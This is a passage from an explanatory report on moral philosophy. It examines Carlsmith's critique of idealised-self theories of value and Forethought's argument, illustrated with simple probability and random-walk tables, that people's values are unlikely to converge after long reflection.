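But Ruth may not favour any one procedure. She might want to reflect alone on some days and in company on others, or change her mind about how to reflect after every book she reads. She can't use the best procedure to choose between them, because she doesn't yet know which one is best.

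This approach also gives special authority to Ruth's opinions about how to reflect. Suppose she wants a colleague to fail, and also wishes she didn't want this. Most theories of idealisation would remove the first desire and keep the second. But both are desires, and Carlsmith asks why a desire about another desire should have the final say. The same question applies to consistency. Ruth may like being consistent, but she likes other things too, and it isn't obvious that she must give up whatever conflicts with consistency.

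The approach also implies that nobody can be wrong about their own procedure. Suppose Colin wants to reflect only with people who already agree with him, and never to hear anything that might unsettle his beliefs. If his preference determines the correct procedure, whatever he concludes is valuable really is valuable for him. Most people don't treat their methods as infallible. If Ruth discovers that her favourite method would make her stop caring about her friends, she may reasonably reject the method.

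### Procedures that support themselves

The answer that Colin would choose a more open procedure if he were better informed appeals to his idealised attitudes, so it depends on how we idealise him. If we say "in the way he would choose if he were correctly idealised", our reasoning is circular.

We could drop the word "correctly" and accept any procedure that people would choose after going through it. Carlsmith objects that far too many procedures would pass this test. If someone brainwashed Ruth into valuing only paperclips, she would probably approve of the brainwashing, because it had led her to value paperclips.

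Ordinary procedures can support themselves too. Rule 2 favours general claims over verdicts on cases. "General claims should outrank verdicts" is itself a general claim, so someone who uses Rule 2 to choose a rule will probably keep Rule 2. Someone who uses Rule 3 judges rules by their verdicts on cases. If he is sure that he may buy the suit, he will reject Rule 2 because it forbids buying it.

A vote can have the same problem. In this invented example, a club with 100 members has to choose a way of making decisions:

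| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Plurality (most first choices wins) | Run-off between the top two | Drawing lots |
| 35 | Run-off between the top two | Drawing lots | Plurality |
| 25 | Drawing lots | Run-off between the top two | Plurality |

If the members decide by plurality, plurality wins with 40 votes. If they hold a run-off, drawing lots comes third and drops out, its 25 supporters switch to supporting the run-off, and the run-off wins by 60 to 40. Plurality and the run-off each win under their own rules, so the members can't choose between them by asking which would win.

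*An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* describes a related weakness in reflective equilibrium. A person stops reflecting when she no longer wants to change anything, but this shows only that her outlook is stable. If she gave up one of two conflicting values early on because that was easier, she is unlikely to regain it.

Adding more checks doesn't help much. Even if we required ten copies of Ruth to think about each step for a thousand years before approving it, a hundred copies might find a mistake that ten would miss, and another thousand might find a mistake in the method of checking. Carlsmith compares this to a game of naming the largest number. In practice Ruth would stop when more checking was no longer worth the trouble, but the constitutive view needs a final result, because that result is supposed to determine what is valuable for her.

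### Agreement in the limit, or some tolerance

One of two replies Carlsmith considers to these difficulties is that the answer may stop changing as people add time, copies and checks, and that different procedures may give the same answer. Nobody would then need to choose between them, and it wouldn't matter if the one-procedure claim were false. He allows that this might happen, but in the discussion of his essay he guessed that agents in general would disagree a great deal, and that even a single person's conclusions would be fairly sensitive to her starting point.

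The other reply is to accept some indeterminacy, as a theory of personal good might do about the farm and the city. Carlsmith expects that hardly any of his plausible idealised selves would want to torture cats or spend their lives eating bricks, so he can call these things mistakes for him even if they disagree about much else. Something could then count as definitely valuable for a person if every acceptable procedure would lead her to value it.

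The suit provides a small test. The table lists what each person keeps under all three rules from the beginning of this report.

| | Rule 1 drops | Rule 2 drops | Rule 3 drops | Kept under every rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | (b) | (b) | (c) | (a) |
| Colin | (c) | (b) | (c) | (a) |
| Ines | (a) | (a) | (c) | (b) |

Ruth and Colin both definitely accept (a), that one must ruin the suit to save the drowning child, while whether they may buy the suit remains unsettled for both. Nobody had to choose a rule for them to agree on (a). Ines doesn't share this agreement, because she definitely accepts only (b), that one may buy the suit. Tolerance also still requires some choice of procedure, because somebody has to decide which procedures are acceptable, and adding one to the list can shorten the last column but never lengthen it.

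One reader of Carlsmith's essay suggested idealising a person in small steps, with the person approving each step before taking the next. She might first get out of danger and get some sleep, then let her rested self decide what to do next. Carlsmith thought this was a reasonable way to decide whom to trust. The reader conceded that the method is much less useful once the obvious problems are fixed, and that even simple steps can shift the balance between a person's conflicting desires.

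Carlsmith concludes that idealised selves are best treated as advisers. A friend of his was upset by the idea that his own idealised self might be a villain. Carlsmith answers that the friend could refuse to follow that self, even if every procedure led to the same villain. On this view, each person decides which procedure has authority over her, and goes on deciding as she reflects. That avoids the circle, but it weakens one of idealisation's main attractions, which was that it could explain how people can be wrong about what to value. Carlsmith admits that he cannot fully explain how such a choice could be more than arbitrary.

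### A dilemma for subjectivists

*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term effects of advanced AI, uses the problem to argue against expecting agreement. The essay is about whether most people, given plenty of time and very capable AI advisers, would come to share an accurate view of what makes the future good and act on it. Its argument about subjectivism is a dilemma.

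If there is an objectively correct way to idealise people, it might bring everyone to the same values. But people usually become subjectivists because they doubt that anything is correct independently of what anyone cares about, and the same doubt seems to apply to an objectively correct procedure. If Colin doesn't endorse the procedure, it is hard to see why he should follow it instead of the one he prefers.

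If there is no objectively correct procedure, each person uses the one she favours. Forethought thinks agreement is then unlikely, because both the procedures and the ethical views they produce contain free parameters. People have to decide whether to resolve conflicts between their preferences, how to weigh intuition against simplicity, which arguments to find persuasive, and how far they are willing to move from their starting views.

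Even people who agree on a great deal have to settle the ethical parameters. Suppose Ruth and Colin both become classical utilitarians. They still have to agree on what happiness is, which experiences contain the most of it, and what kinds of brain or machine produce it most efficiently. Many of these experiences would be ones no human has ever had. People who aren't utilitarians must also decide what matters besides welfare, and how much of one good is worth giving up for another.

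The first half of the dilemma is weaker than the second. Someone can doubt that there are objective values and still think that some ways of forming desires are objectively better. Sobel's argument for information is an example, and so is Street's claim that a person who won't take the necessary means to an end hasn't really adopted it. Wei Dai's third possibility, mentioned earlier, has the same structure. These standards would correct Colin's mistakes about surgery or flights to Rome, but would leave most of the parameters on Forethought's lists unsettled.

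### How quickly small disagreements add up

The more free parameters a procedure has, the less likely two people are to agree on all of them. Suppose they have a 0.9 chance of agreeing on each parameter, independently of the others. This figure is only an illustration, since nobody has measured it. Their chance of agreeing on all n parameters is then 0.9ⁿ, which is about 0.35 for 10 parameters and 0.12 for 20.

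Real parameters are probably not independent. People who agree about pleasure may well agree about animals, because the same temperament or argument influences both. Suppose that with probability c a single common cause settles every parameter at once, so that the two people agree on all of them (with probability 0.9) or on none. Otherwise the parameters are independent, as before. The chance of complete agreement is then

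0.9c + (1 − c) × 0.9ⁿ.

| Strength of the common cause (c) | 10 parameters | 20 parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| 0.9 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

A strong common cause therefore removes most of the effect of having many parameters. But it can't raise the chance of complete agreement above 0.9, because two people who agree on everything must agree on the first parameter, and the chance of that is 0.9. Correlation can also lower the chance of complete agreement. If each of the ten parameters has a 0.1 chance of dividing two people, and no two parameters divide the same pair of people, then every pair disagrees about exactly one parameter and the chance of complete agreement is zero.

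The one-answer claim is far more demanding because it covers all human beings. Suppose each person has a 0.999 chance of reaching the most common answer on each of 10 parameters, independently of everyone else. The chance that 100 people all reach it on every parameter is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. For 1,000 people, it is less than one in 20,000. Agreement across humanity would therefore need something that leads people to the same answers, not just a high rate of agreement.

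The calculation treats every difference as a failure, which is too strict for many purposes. If Ruth counts her own child's suffering 10 times as heavily as a stranger's and Colin counts his child's 11 times as heavily, they will agree about nearly every choice. Forethought can object to small differences because it assumes that only a narrow range of futures would be close to the best. Without that assumption, the free parameters are still evidence against complete agreement, but they allow a good deal of practical agreement.

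### Why present agreement may not last

People with very different outlooks already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good. Forethought doubts that this agreement shows much about what they would value once idealised. Health is useful for almost any purpose, so people can agree that it is good without sharing any final aim. Carlsmith gave much the same reason when he compared two kinds of utilitarian.

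People also have practical reasons to conform. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the United States government, after its president reported a revelation. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Agreement that began this way might not survive if the pressure disappeared.

Forethought compares reflection to a walk. Two people who start at the same place and each walk ten metres will still be close together, whichever directions they choose, but after a hundred miles they may be far apart. On this view, people agree now partly because they have hardly begun to reflect.

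A note to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* models each person's outlook as an independent random walk from a shared starting point. The average distance between two people's outlooks then grows with the square root of time, so it doubles when the time quadruples.

The result depends on what the steps are like. The table gives the typical gap between two people when each person's outlook is a number and each round of reflection changes it by a random step of typical size 1. In the middle column, their steps have a correlation of 0.9, perhaps because they hear the same arguments. In the last column, the steps are independent, but each round also halves each person's distance from a common resting point, as in the models described earlier.

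| Rounds of reflection | Independent steps | Steps with a correlation of 0.9 | Independent steps with a common pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 14 | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 141 | 45 | 1.6 |

Hearing the same arguments slows the drift but doesn't stop it. A pull towards the same views keeps people close together indefinitely, although chance still prevents them from agreeing exactly. The random walk therefore shows only that people would drift apart if nothing drew them together, and whether anything does is disputed.

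There is also some reason to question the ten metres. Human societies have developed separately for thousands of years, yet the 60 that Curry and his colleagues studied still praised the same seven kinds of cooperation. That looks more like the effect of a shared influence than random drift. But that influence may be the practical need to cooperate, which Forethought would expect to weaken as people became richer and depended less on one another.

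### The realist's reply

A realist, who believes in independent truths about value, can easily answer Enoch's question about why we should idealise people. Idealising people makes them better at finding those truths, just as looking after a watch keeps it accurate. A realist can also deny that the parameters are free. There may be a correct answer about how much a stranger's suffering matters, and people might agree because they had all found it.

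The arithmetic then looks different. Suppose each parameter is a yes-or-no question, and two people each have a 0.95 chance of answering it correctly, making their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on about 90% of questions, so the probability that they agree on all of ten questions is about 0.37. If further reflection raises their accuracy to 0.999, that probability rises to 0.98. Realists can hope for this improvement because, on their view, the questions have correct answers. Subjectivists need some other reason to think that agreement would increase.

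Realism would give the one-procedure claim a clear meaning, but the realist would still have to work out which procedure is accurate. We can compare a moral judgement with the moral facts only by making more moral judgements. In the discussion of his essay, Carlsmith argued that realists can't explain why our beliefs should match moral facts that lie outside the natural world, and that comparing ethics with mathematics doesn't solve the problem. One reader replied that humans may not have been clever enough to find the explanation yet. Both points seem fair.

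Forethought thinks agreement is more likely if moral realism is true, but still far from guaranteed, because most people might find the moral truth strange and unwelcome. If moral beliefs necessarily motivate people, some may prefer not to learn what morality requires. If moral beliefs don't necessarily motivate people, everyone might accept the same moral truths and still want different things.

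The essay also considers the hope that humans would agree with each other, even if aliens and AIs would not, less plausible than either very broad agreement or almost none. It argues that shared human preferences are too vague to settle all the free parameters. Something else would have to lead people to agree, such as much better arguments for the correct view, or something about good experiences that makes anyone who has them believe they are good. But either would probably influence other kinds of mind as well.

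This is a strong argument against expecting humans to agree on every detail. It is weaker against expecting rough agreement, because humans share fears, attachments and an aversion to pain that an alien might lack. These attitudes could lead all humans to reject some ways of living, even if they gave little basis for deciding which of a million unfamiliar pleasures is best.

Some commenters on the essay, like one of Carlsmith's readers, hoped that after reflection they would still want other people to get what they want, especially people who are similar to them now. Forethought accepts that this would make agreement more likely but doubts that the similarity would last. It suggests that someone who expects the similarity to last may be like a six-year-old who is sure that she and her classmate will be best friends for ever.

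### Choosing a procedure before knowing the result

People might also settle on a procedure by agreement. Forethought observes that nobody yet knows what they would value after long reflection. Ruth and Colin might therefore agree on a procedure now, when neither can tell whom it will favour, although they would quarrel about it once they knew the results.

This may be the most practical answer to who should decide, but it would not show that the chosen procedure was correct. A different group might have chosen another, and anyone who had refused to take part could ask why the result should apply to them. A shared procedure would not ensure shared values either, since Ruth and Colin both followed Rule 1 and reached opposite conclusions about the suit.
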